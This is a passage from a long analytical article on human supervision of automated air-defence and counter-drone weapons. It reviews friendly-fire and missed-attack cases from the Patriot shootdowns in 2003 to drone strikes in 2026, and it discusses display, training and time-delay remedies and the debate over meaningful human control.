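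Riggs' reporting doesn't entirely fit the description of bored crews who trusted the machine completely. In Kuwait before the invasion, he saw false missile tracks appear repeatedly on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the command post door and shouted "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down an F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army didn't tell some of the units in Kuwait.

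These crews had enough alarms to keep them alert, and the battalion's officers were demanding an explanation from Raytheon. But the crews couldn't tell a false missile track from a real one. According to Riggs' sources, the track on the night White died looked unlike any false track the crews had seen.

Crews also caught some errors. The day after the shootdown, the same forward battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs' sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Supervision failed to prevent the two shootdowns, but nobody has published a count of the mistakes it did prevent, so its overall success rate is unknown.

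Hawley's 1992 warning deserves some weight because it predates the evidence. An investigator told him his paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war. But Hawley admits that specialists are much better at predicting the kinds of errors people will make than how many they will make or when.

He doesn't oppose automatic fire either. He writes that operators who insist on controlling too much could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. He wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they need to check it, which takes much longer than learning a drill.

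### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to engage, even in self-defence. They could fire only if an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. The controller knew more about where friendly aircraft were than a Patriot crew did, but reaching one took time, and a missile at three times the speed of sound covers about 10 kilometres in 10 seconds.

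Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for such a request. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign and, luckily, faced no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The Army also revised its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the system's classification of a track. But instructors mostly added this material to older courses without lengthening them much, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

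New software and a larger battalion command post were also supposed to help. The command post would give a bigger team a fuller picture of the air traffic, instead of leaving engagements to two people in a truck. When the Army tested the new arrangement in 2006, Hawley saw what he considered "all-too-frequent" simulated fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, similar to those of 2003.

The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) found that the software in that test increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. DOT&E reported that in ground tests of the next version, Patriot misclassified some targets, engaged some it should have left alone, and failed to engage others it should have engaged. Because Patriot made both kinds of engagement error, setting the software to fire less readily would not have been enough to fix it.

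In 2013, DOT&E reported that training still did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements. The Army had worsened the problem by transferring many experienced operators out of the test unit before the test. DOT&E repeated the finding in 2015, but it was still relying on the same test, so the repetition isn't evidence of a second failure.

In a report covering operational tests up to November 2017, DOT&E found that Patriot had successfully engaged all five targets but that training remained inadequate for complex engagements. The office had now reached this conclusion about training for four successive software versions. The finding predates Patriot's heavy use in Ukraine, and crews with recent combat experience may well be better prepared.

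Hitting all five targets doesn't show whether a crew would have held fire on a friendly jet. In 2013 and 2015, DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with many aircraft of different types, and to launch some targets without announcing when. It also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the kind of weapon the crew in Kuwait thought they were shooting at.

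## Failures of ship defences, short-range air defences and counter-drone systems

The failures of other defensive weapons are less well documented publicly than Patriot's, but they are more varied. A ship's gun has automatically fired at the wrong object, crews have chosen to fire missiles at airliners and at their own jets, and drones have reached bases without anyone firing at them. Requiring human approval would have changed the outcome in only a few of these cases.

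### Phalanx guns that hit the wrong thing

On 25 February 1991, the American frigate USS *Jarrett* was sailing near the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the battleship, two to three miles away. One went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

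The Pentagon's account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, attributes the burst to a malfunction but doesn't identify the fault. A malfunction is plausible because chaff should fail the gun's tests for a target. Once the cloud has opened, it drifts with the wind at perhaps 10 m/s, far below any missile's speed. But without knowing the speed limits the crew had set, it is impossible to tell whether the gun malfunctioned or correctly applied settings that allowed it to fire at chaff.

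The sources also disagree about what the ships were defending against. GulfLINK places the burst during an Iraqi missile attack that a British destroyer defeated. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, when the crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well blown up by Iraqi troops and gave a missile warning. In that version, a human false alarm led to the chaff launch, and the gun then fired at the chaff.

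Neither account gives the time the operator had to stop the gun or mentions an attempt to do so. Blocking fire towards the *Missouri* in advance would have been more dependable than relying on the operator to intervene. The battleship was about 270 metres long, so at 4 kilometres it took up at most 4 degrees of the horizon. Blocking a 20-degree sector around it would have prevented the gun from firing in about 6% of directions, though someone would have had to adjust the sector as the ships moved.

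The second case happened during an exercise west of Hawaii on 4 June 1996. A US Navy A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* to practise with its Phalanx, but the gun shot down the jet instead. Both aviators ejected and survived. A Japanese navy official suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

Japan's official investigation blamed human error, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Investigators found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the jet to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake.

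How long the officer needed to wait depended on the length of the tow cable. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the jet was flying at 340 knots (175 m/s). American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind it, or 23 seconds at that speed, while a Japanese official said 100 metres, or about half a second. The American figure is easier to believe, since few pilots would tow a live-fire target as close as 100 metres. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial record, gives a longer distance of 5.5 to 6 kilometres.

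A Phalanx selecting its own target would normally have engaged the jet, which was due to arrive first. The reports don't give the control mode. The officer's order may have approved a single engagement or allowed the gun to be switched to automatic, but in either case a person released the gun too early. The exercise partly tested how quickly the ship could respond, which gave the crew a reason to hurry.

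### The South African gun accident

In October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatla and fired along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Early press reports said a computer fault might have been the cause, and writers still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its operators.

The army's inquiry attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, reportedly a small sheared pin in the gun's traversing mechanism. If that is correct, the gun did not select the soldiers as targets, and the accident is poor evidence about automatic target selection. Public accounts do not make clear which control mode the gun was in. Requiring a person to approve firing would have helped little once the barrel swung during a burst, but a physical stop that kept it from pointing at the neighbouring guns might have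 saved the soldiers.

### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that can run engagements automatically, but the captain authorised this one himself. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

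Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. Its data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the IFF equipment querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had flown on. The large displays didn't show altitude directly, so the crew had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

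The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had heard that Iranian fighters might be operating from the same airfield. Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the shootdown. The captain had nearly four times as long as an operator has against the lone drone recognised at 4 kilometres, but his crew was giving him false information.

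On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew operating a Tor, a short-range missile system on a single vehicle, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said the operator had about ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach his superiors.

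Iran's final accident report, published in 2021, traces the mistake to well before those ten seconds, when the crew moved the vehicle without realigning it properly. This left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner to the south-east, at 143 degrees, appeared in the west-south-west, at 250 degrees. The operator took it for a cruise missile, tried to report it and got no answer. He then fired without the authorisation his procedures required, and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

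The Tor crew was supposed to fire only if both the operator and the command centre approved. Under the procedures, the operator had to hold fire if the command centre did not reply, but the vehicle evidently did not prevent him from firing. A Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner, but considered Iran's explanation incomplete and poorly supported.

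The ten-second figure comes from the force that fired, which had an interest in making the decision look rushed. Even if it is right, the crew could have found the alignment error at any time after moving the vehicle, and the authorities could have closed the airspace before the airliner took off.

### The USS *Gettysburg* and its own jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile brought down one jet after its crew ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it, according to Air Force Times (2025).

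The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation at length. The Houthis had just attacked the carrier group with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook Navy jets for more cruise missiles. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the people on watch didn't know that it wasn't working that night. Link 16, a data network through which aircraft report their positions, had also been dropping out.

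The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing as the jets came back, a landing helicopter had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and the radar on the surveillance plane overhead was faulty. The cruiser's crew believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

A crew that doesn't know its IFF is broken can greatly overestimate the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile. Suppose ten friendly aircraft approach the ship for every hostile one, and working IFF gets no reply from 2% of friendly aircraft. A silent aircraft then has an 83% chance of being hostile. If the IFF is broken, no aircraft replies, so the chance is only 9%, the same as before the crew checked for a reply.

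The Navy held the captain responsible and called his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". It also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain a clear picture. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

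The captain decided to fire, so in practice a human approved the shots, although the accounts don't give the Aegis setting or how long he had to decide. Others had information that could have helped him. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on the tracks, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other, so a faster order could at best have stopped the second.

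The Navy later found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

A German frigate made a similar mistake in the Red Sea ten months earlier. It fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 surveillance drone, and both missed, according to *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024). The control mode is unknown.

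The more recent downing of three American F-15s in Kuwait probably doesn't belong with these cases. In March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences for shooting down the jets, whose six crew members all ejected. The EurAsian Times later relayed a report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot them down. If so, the incident is not evidence about ground-based weapons.

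### Attacks that nobody stopped

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet well before it fired, but Iraqi aircraft often flew there without attacking American ships. The jet launched the first missile from roughly 40 kilometres away. At 300 m/s, the missile took a little over two minutes to reach the ship. The crew did not recognise the missiles on radar, and a lookout saw the first only seconds before it hit.

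The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode and could not fire. The Navy's investigation faulted the captain and the officer directing the ship's defence for leaving it unprepared. Both received reprimands and left the service. Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but this isn't certain, because the crew hadn't turned the ship to give its weapons a clear view of the threat.

The *Stark* and the *Jarrett* were frigates of the same class with the same type of gun. Four years after the *Stark* incident, a captain who had studied it had good reason to leave the gun on automatic, as the *Jarrett*'s captain did.

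Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, had no gun or missile that could shoot down a drone, so the control mode made no difference there. On 28 January 2024, a drone hit its living quarters while most of the 350 troops were asleep, killing three soldiers. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported the first explanation, that the defenders might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base.

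According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, the military's early assessment was instead that the drone probably flew too low for the base to detect it. The outpost had jammers and other electronic warfare equipment, but these were useless against a drone nobody had noticed.

Iran Times (2025) reports that the Army's full investigation found the attack was most likely preventable. An intelligence warning had reached the outpost about 90 minutes before the attack. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that four months earlier, the regional command had refused a request for a weapon that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The command had also refused to provide a better radar. Investigators criticised the outpost's leaders for failing to imagine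 the danger, although those leaders' superiors had made the same mistake.

A similar attack killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. The Army's report found that no radar or other defence detected the drone and no alarm sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Soldiers had left their bunkers after an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike. In KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News report, soldiers recall hearing an unusual sound for about ten seconds before the impact.

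The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* cites an official who said the drone was a jet-powered Shahed. If it flew at 140 m/s, it was almost 170 kilometres away when the loudspeaker announced the "all clear". A radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a drone at an altitude of 100 metres only within about 60 kilometres, or seven minutes of flight. The port's own radar therefore could not have shown that the danger was over, though more distant sensors might have helped.

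The report said the Army had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers and recommended no disciplinary action. Some of the soldiers disagreed and told reporters that commanders had ignored warnings about the port's poor protection. The control mode of the nearby defences is unknown, but it makes little difference because neither an operator nor a computer can engage a drone without a track.

### Birds, airliners and civilian drones

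A drone's rotors can help a radar tell it from a bird. A blade 12 centimetres long turning 5,000 times a minute has a tip speed of about 63 m/s, which adds a rapid flicker to the echo. A bird's wings beat only a few times a second. But the flicker is much weaker than the echo from the drone's body, so the radar may pick it up only when the drone is close and little time is left.

In October 2024, a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers in a dining hall at an Israeli army training base, partly because Israeli forces had lost track of it. According to Ynetnews' *This is how the Hezbollah UAV evaded detection, with fatal results*, they tracked the drone at first and tried twice to shoot it down. It then disappeared from radar, and the air force assumed it had crashed into the sea. It hit the base about half an hour later.

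Investigators later found a minute and a half of radar data that could have shown either the drone or a flock of birds. Hundreds of other objects, including birds, were flying low at the time. If 300 of them were birds, a filter that rejected 99% of birds would still have left three false tracks alongside the drone. A civilian also reported a suspicious aircraft to the police, but a helicopter matching the description was flying in the same area.

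The air force commander responded by ordering more cautious alerts, even if this meant more false alarms. Two months later, a drone from Yemen hit an apartment building in Yavne without any siren sounding. The air force had noticed it flying near other aircraft that it didn't consider hostile. i24NEWS's *IDF probe says Air Force at fault for Houthi UAV* reports that the defenders held fire because they suspected the drone was civilian and had not tracked it continuously. LPH INFO's French-language report *Drone sur Yavné* says they had sent a combat helicopter to destroy it, and that the residents were out and nobody was hurt.

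Holding fire was reasonable if the object might have carried people or the shot could have endangered the aircraft nearby. It is harder to justify if the only doubt was whether the drone was hostile or civilian, since shooting down a civilian drone would probably have caused only property damage.

The decision to sound the siren should have been much easier than the decision to fire. If a missed warning does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, then under the threshold formula the siren should sound once the probability of a threat reaches 1/201, or about 0.5%. The air force had tied the siren to the same classification as the weapon, so doubt about firing also left residents without a warning. Its investigators called this an error and recommended wider warnings when the classification is unclear.

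People can also confuse a nearby drone with a distant airliner when judging by eye. An airliner with a 36-metre wingspan looks as wide at 9 kilometres as a 1-metre drone does at 250 metres. If the airliner crosses the view at 200 m/s, it appears to move as fast as the drone does when flying at about 6 m/s. A radar that measures distance could immediately distinguish the two.

In September 2025, Danish soldiers at the Borris firing range fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes evidence found by the broadcaster TV2, including a text message, that suggests the target may have been a passenger plane. The Danish defence command gives a different version of events, and the case remains disputed. The available account doesn't identify the weapon or its control mode, so the incident is evidence only about the difficulty of identifying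 drones.

### Two laser engagements in Texas

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired an anti-drone laser at a suspected Mexican cartel drone near El Paso. An official told NPR that the target appeared to have been a foil party balloon, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* also cites an official who confirmed that the target was a balloon, but it attributes the shot to the military. *‘Our heads are exploding’* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) instead reports that the laser hit nothing.

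The aviation regulator closed the airspace over El Paso for several hours because of the laser, and airlines had to cancel flights. No published account gives the control mode or how long the operators watched the object. A balloon has no motors and drifts with the wind, so in an 8 m/s wind it moves 240 metres downwind in half a minute. An object that holds a course across the wind is almost certainly not a balloon. This check needs a good track and an estimate of the wind at the object's height, but waiting half a minute would have added little risk if the object posed no immediate threat.

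About two weeks later, the military shot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, 50 miles south-east of El Paso, that turned out to belong to CBP. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) identifies the weapon as a LOCUST, the same type of laser used near El Paso. Altman and Newdick date the incident to Wednesday 25 February, while Funk and Toropin put it on Thursday. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that CBP hadn't told the Pentagon its drone would be there.

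The government described the drone as "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. It did not publish the laser's control mode, the time available or the evidence that made the drone look threatening.

Unlike the El Paso object, this one was a drone, and a better camera might only have confirmed that. Border forces also need to know who is flying a drone. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day, so a drone's presence there does not by itself indicate an attack. A shared flight schedule that the laser's operators could check before firing would probably have prevented the mistake.

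Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate both incidents. Her letter, Duckworth (2026), contrasts a Pentagon nominee's claim of 14 months of coordination before the El Paso engagement with the aviation regulator's view that "it was not well coordinated". No findings seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The military kept using lasers at the border. In August, it used one to shoot down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley that it attributed to Mexican cartels, according to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026).

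### Why the cases can't rank the control modes

The table compares the cases in which a weapon fired at the wrong target or an attack got through. It omits the mechanical accident at Lohatla and the disputed or poorly documented cases.

| Case | Control mode | Time available | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Standby | Just over 2 minutes of missile flight | Captain and watch officer left the ship unprepared |
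| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Approval | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew misread correct data |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Automatic | Unknown | Unexplained malfunction |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | Unknown; an officer ordered fire | About 23 seconds until the target followed, on the American cable length | Officer ordered fire too early |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Approval, without the required authorisation | About 10 seconds, according to Iran | Misaligned system and unauthorised launch |
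| Tower 22, 2024 | No weapon that could shoot down drones | 90 minutes from the intelligence warning | Most likely preventable |
| Israeli training base, 2024 | Unknown | About half an hour after losing the track | Air force thought the drone had crashed |
| Yavne, 2024 | People decided not to fire | Unknown | Air force failed to protect and warn residents |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Human decision; Aegis setting unknown | Unknown | Captain's decision was wrong |
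| Fort Hancock, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None published |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Unknown; no track | About 10 seconds of audible warning | Defences did not detect the drone |

The deadliest mistakes in the table, two airliner shootdowns that killed 466 people, followed human decisions. The only wrongful shot that certainly came from automatic mode killed nobody. This doesn't show that automatic mode is safer, because the *Vincennes* and the Tor fired missiles with a much longer range than the Phalanx, and captains tend to choose automatic mode when few friendly aircraft are nearby.

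Comparing the modes would also require the number of engagements in each, which no military has published. Suppose approval mode produced five wrongful shots in 5,000 engagements, a rate of 0.1%, and automatic mode produced one. If automatic mode was used in 100 engagements, its rate would be 1%, ten times as high. If it was used in 2,000, its rate would be 0.05%, half as high.

Israel's figures come closest. By October 2024, attackers had launched about 1,200 drones at the country, and 221 of them (18%) had hit Israeli territory. But the figures don't separate shots that a person approved from those fired automatically, and they don't count friendly aircraft that the defences engaged by mistake.

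The published record is also incomplete. The balloon near El Paso became news because the regulator closed the city's airspace. Newspapers may never report an automatic gun that shoots at a seagull far out at sea, or an operator who stops the gun from hitting a friendly helicopter.

Even full disclosure might not provide enough data to compare the two modes. If one mode wrongly engaged 0.1% of the time and the other 0.2%, a standard statistical test would need roughly 24,000 engagements in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Probably no navy has fought nearly that many with its close-in guns.

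## Ways to make supervision effective, and the dispute over whether it is real control

An operator's chances of catching a mistake can improve in either control mode, though nobody has the data to rank the two modes. Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of them cheap compared with the weapon, but have tested few of them on weapon crews. Critics doubt that any of these remedies can turn supervision into real control.

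### Earlier detection

In the earlier example of a friendly jet closing at 300 m/s, the operator needed 11.5 seconds to veto the shot and had only 10. Recognising the jet at 5.45 kilometres instead of 5 would have given the operator just enough time. Extra distance helps most with slow objects. One more kilometre adds 20 seconds with a 50 m/s drone, but little more than a second with an 800 m/s missile.

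A better radar gives the operator no extra time if the crew uses it to open fire earlier. If the recognition distance and the gun's opening range both grow by a kilometre, the ship is safer from missiles, but the operator still has 10 seconds to save the jet.

More time doesn't correct false information either. Bode and Watts attribute the ten seconds the Tor crew had before the loss of Flight 752 to the system's short-range radar. A longer-range radar would have given the crew more time, but they would still have seen the airliner in the wrong place because their bearings were off by 107 degrees. A civilian radar feed might have helped more. Every airliner would have appeared twice on the screen, at the same distance but 107 degrees apart, and the crew could have noticed the fault before any aircraft seemed threatening.

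### What the screen should show

*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* recommends showing operators how uncertain a classification is and how old the data are. Operators should be able to open a track's camera view with a single action, and the display should gather the relevant evidence in one place and remove clutter when many tracks appear.

Past mistakes suggest what such a display could add. On the *Gettysburg*, a line reading "no IFF replies from any aircraft tonight" would have shown the watch that a missing reply was not evidence that an aircraft was hostile. On the *Vincennes*, an upward arrow beside the airliner's symbol would have shown that the plane was climbing.

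Longer explanations are less certain to help. After their trial with students, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang revised their display for supervising search drones and tested it on 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. When two events happened at once, 64% of the online workers who saw brief explanations understood both, against 48% of those who saw detailed ones. Each recording had an average of only about 16 viewers, so the gap amounts to two or three people. But it fits the participants' most common complaint, which was that things happened too fast.

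A second event also reduced checking. With one event, more than 80% of the online workers looked at the drone's video to confirm the event, or said they wanted to, but only about 20% looked at both videos when there were two.

One drone wrongly reported a person on the ground, and five of the seven experienced participants believed it. The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, but every version of the display included explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The test shows only that the explanations did not keep most of these participants from believing the false report.

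An accurate explanation can also mislead. "Classified as missile: fast, descending, no IFF reply" would have accurately described the Tornado. The operator needs to see evidence against the label too, such as a track that began over friendly territory or follows a return corridor.

### A clear sign of what the weapon will do

Cowen and Williams (2021) warn in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* that training can't make up for displays that hide what the automation is doing and who is in control. Both work for Monterey Technologies, a company that studies how people use machines, and they wrote the paper for a NATO-affiliated air power centre in Germany.

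When a gun's mode depends on the target and the sector, a label on each tracked target, such as "fires in 8 seconds" or "waiting for approval", would be clearer than a lamp marked "AUTO". Operators could then see what will happen if they do nothing, which is what they get wrong in mode confusion.

The person giving orders needs the same information. In 2003, the Patriot tactical director reportedly ordered launchers to ready without realising that this would let them fire. The message "one target selected; launcher will fire when ready" might have stopped him if it had appeared on his own screen. No published trial seems to have tested such a message with a missile crew. Twenty countdowns at once could also clutter the screen.

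### Stopping a shot late

A control that lets the operator hold fire on a single track might have helped Patriot crews. It matters most in a raid, when stopping all fire to save one friendly aircraft may let several missiles through.

If the operator can also recall the interceptor after launch, the decision no longer has to come before firing. The interceptor's flight time, *K*/*u*, drops out of the formula for the decision window:

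window with recall = (*R* − *K*)/*v* − machine delay.

This lengthens the window from about 47 seconds to 60 for the interceptor drone described earlier, and from 16 seconds to 41 in the example of a destroyer hitting a ballistic missile at 25 kilometres. It adds no time for a gun. The 60- and 41-second figures are upper limits, since the command needs a moment to reach the interceptor and take effect.

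Recalling a weapon after launch has drawbacks. An aborted missile destroys itself and cannot be reused, and jamming can cut the link needed to recall a drone. Crews may also launch more readily if they expect to reconsider, and then fail to do so. Patriot crews could already abort missiles in flight in 2003, but nobody aborted the ones that killed Lieutenant White.

### Automatic fire for some targets, approval for the rest

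A crew could restrict automatic fire to objects that are hard to confuse with aircraft. Few friendly aircraft fly low at twice the speed of sound (about 680 m/s), so a gun might fire automatically at anything approaching faster than that and require approval for anything slower. This would often suit the time available, since the supersonic missile leaves 4 seconds and the attack drone 59. The subsonic missile is more difficult because it may leave only 12 seconds and can look much like a low-flying jet, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew confused the two.

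Like other filters, this one would let some attackers through. For example, a missile that slowed to 650 m/s in a turn would no longer qualify for automatic fire, just as it got close.

Filtering by target type also requires a sensor that can tell the types apart. In 2003, Patriot's software reportedly gave an F/A-18 the symbol for a ballistic missile, although the two fly very differently. Even so, a filter can be more reliable than a frightened person. Bode and Watts reason that the Tor's software could not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile because their flight differs too much, which suggests that the crew made that mistake.

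Cowen and Williams also want automation that weakens gradually, with warnings, instead of failing suddenly. Their example is an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software adds engine power to hold position, so everything seems normal until the engine reaches its limit. If the display shows the power rising, the supervisor can act before then.

The equivalent on a gun might be to warn the operator when IFF replies become rare or two sensors disagree, then return the affected tracks to approval mode. In the raid of twenty drones, a lone operator had time to judge five, so this would work only if no more than five tracks were doubtful.

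This remedy fails when the software is wrong but reports high confidence. An enemy could also exploit it by jamming the sensors to force the gun into approval mode, then sending more drones than the operator can judge. The crew needs to decide in advance what the gun should do in that case.

### Training with rare errors inserted

Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with simulated critical events to keep operators alert. Some airport X-ray machines do this for security screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags. A gun's training software could similarly show a friendly jet with a hostile label. If real mistakes occur once in 200 watches, adding one artificial mistake per watch would give operators about 200 times as much practice at spotting them.

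Operators would soon learn that almost every odd track is a test. That does little harm if they respond to all odd tracks in the same way, since holding fire on an artificial one endangers no one. But an artificial track could distract them from a real one, so the software has to remove it as soon as a real threat appears. Crews can practise the hardest cases in a simulator.

Longer training courses would also help, but Bode and Watts, who call stringent training necessary, say it "is not a panacea". Training might cut the time a veto takes from 11.5 seconds to 8, but it is unlikely to cut it to the 4 seconds available against a supersonic missile.

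### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 essay by policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes a legal minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could require a longer delay where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

Viteznik bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers couldn't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. She takes ten seconds as the point where waiting becomes harmful, because position reports delayed by ten seconds made it harder for troops to tell friend from enemy.

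Neither comparison fits a weapon operator very well. A driver looks up at the road, whereas an operator may have to check another system to find out whose aircraft is on the screen. The ten-second result is about outdated data, but an operator who thinks for ten seconds can still have a continuously updating screen. The earlier rough breakdown of a veto allowed four seconds for noticing and understanding the engagement, so a five-second delay would leave one second to check for contrary evidence.

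The main attraction of the proposed five-second delay is that an inspector could verify it, because a computer can record whether the time passed. Directive 3000.09's standard of human judgement is unspecific, and Viteznik argues that an operator could satisfy it by merely scanning a recommendation before authorising it. A drone flying at 50 m/s would travel only 250 metres during the delay.

Without exceptions, the rule would make Trophy useless and stop ships' guns from defending against the fastest missiles. The Goalkeeper reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from detection to destruction, so the delay would leave it half a second to fire. But the essay exempts active protection systems, naming Trophy and Israel's Iron Fist, as well as defences against rockets, artillery and mortars, and "other inbound intercepts". Commanders could also waive the delay for operational reasons.

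| Weapon and target | Time for a decision | Does a five-second wait fit? | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy, grenade from 100 m | Under 0.33 s | No | Excluded |
| Ship's gun, supersonic missile | 4 s | No | Excluded as an inbound intercept |
| Ship's gun, subsonic missile | 12 s | Yes | Excluded as an inbound intercept |
| Land-based Phalanx, mortar shell | About 12 s | Yes | Excluded |
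| Ship's gun, crewed boat | Often minutes | Yes | Covered, unless waived |
| Gun, attack drone seen at 4 km | 59 s | Yes | Unclear |
| Gun, small drone noticed at 500 m | 10 s | Yes, with half the time left | Unclear |

Viteznik justifies the exclusions on physical grounds, but the mortar and subsonic missile examples leave enough time for the delay. The essay also doesn't mention drones. An attack drone that explodes on impact is arguably an inbound munition, while a reconnaissance drone is more like a platform, which the rule would cover. A defender may not know which kind is approaching.

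Tying the exclusions to the type of target creates a more serious problem, because the software may have misidentified the target. The essay's main historical example is the Tornado, which Patriot had labelled an anti-radiation missile. The shot would therefore have counted as an inbound intercept, and no delay would have applied. If the British inquiry's figure of about a minute is right, rather than the essay's figure of under ten seconds, a five-second minimum would probably have changed nothing anyway.

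A delay doesn't guarantee attention either. If a system recommends engaging twenty drones at the same moment and starts a five-second timer for each, the operator has an average of a quarter of a second to consider each drone before the timers run out.

### Acceptable control or a bad precedent

Bode and Watts credit Article 36, a British campaign group, with introducing the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Article 36 (2016) proposed that such control needs predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability. It presented these as a framework and did not say how much of each is enough.

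The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty based on this idea. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the Campaign, Docherty (2020) says that switching a weapon on is not sufficient control, and that operators should understand the weapon and their surroundings and have enough time to deliberate.

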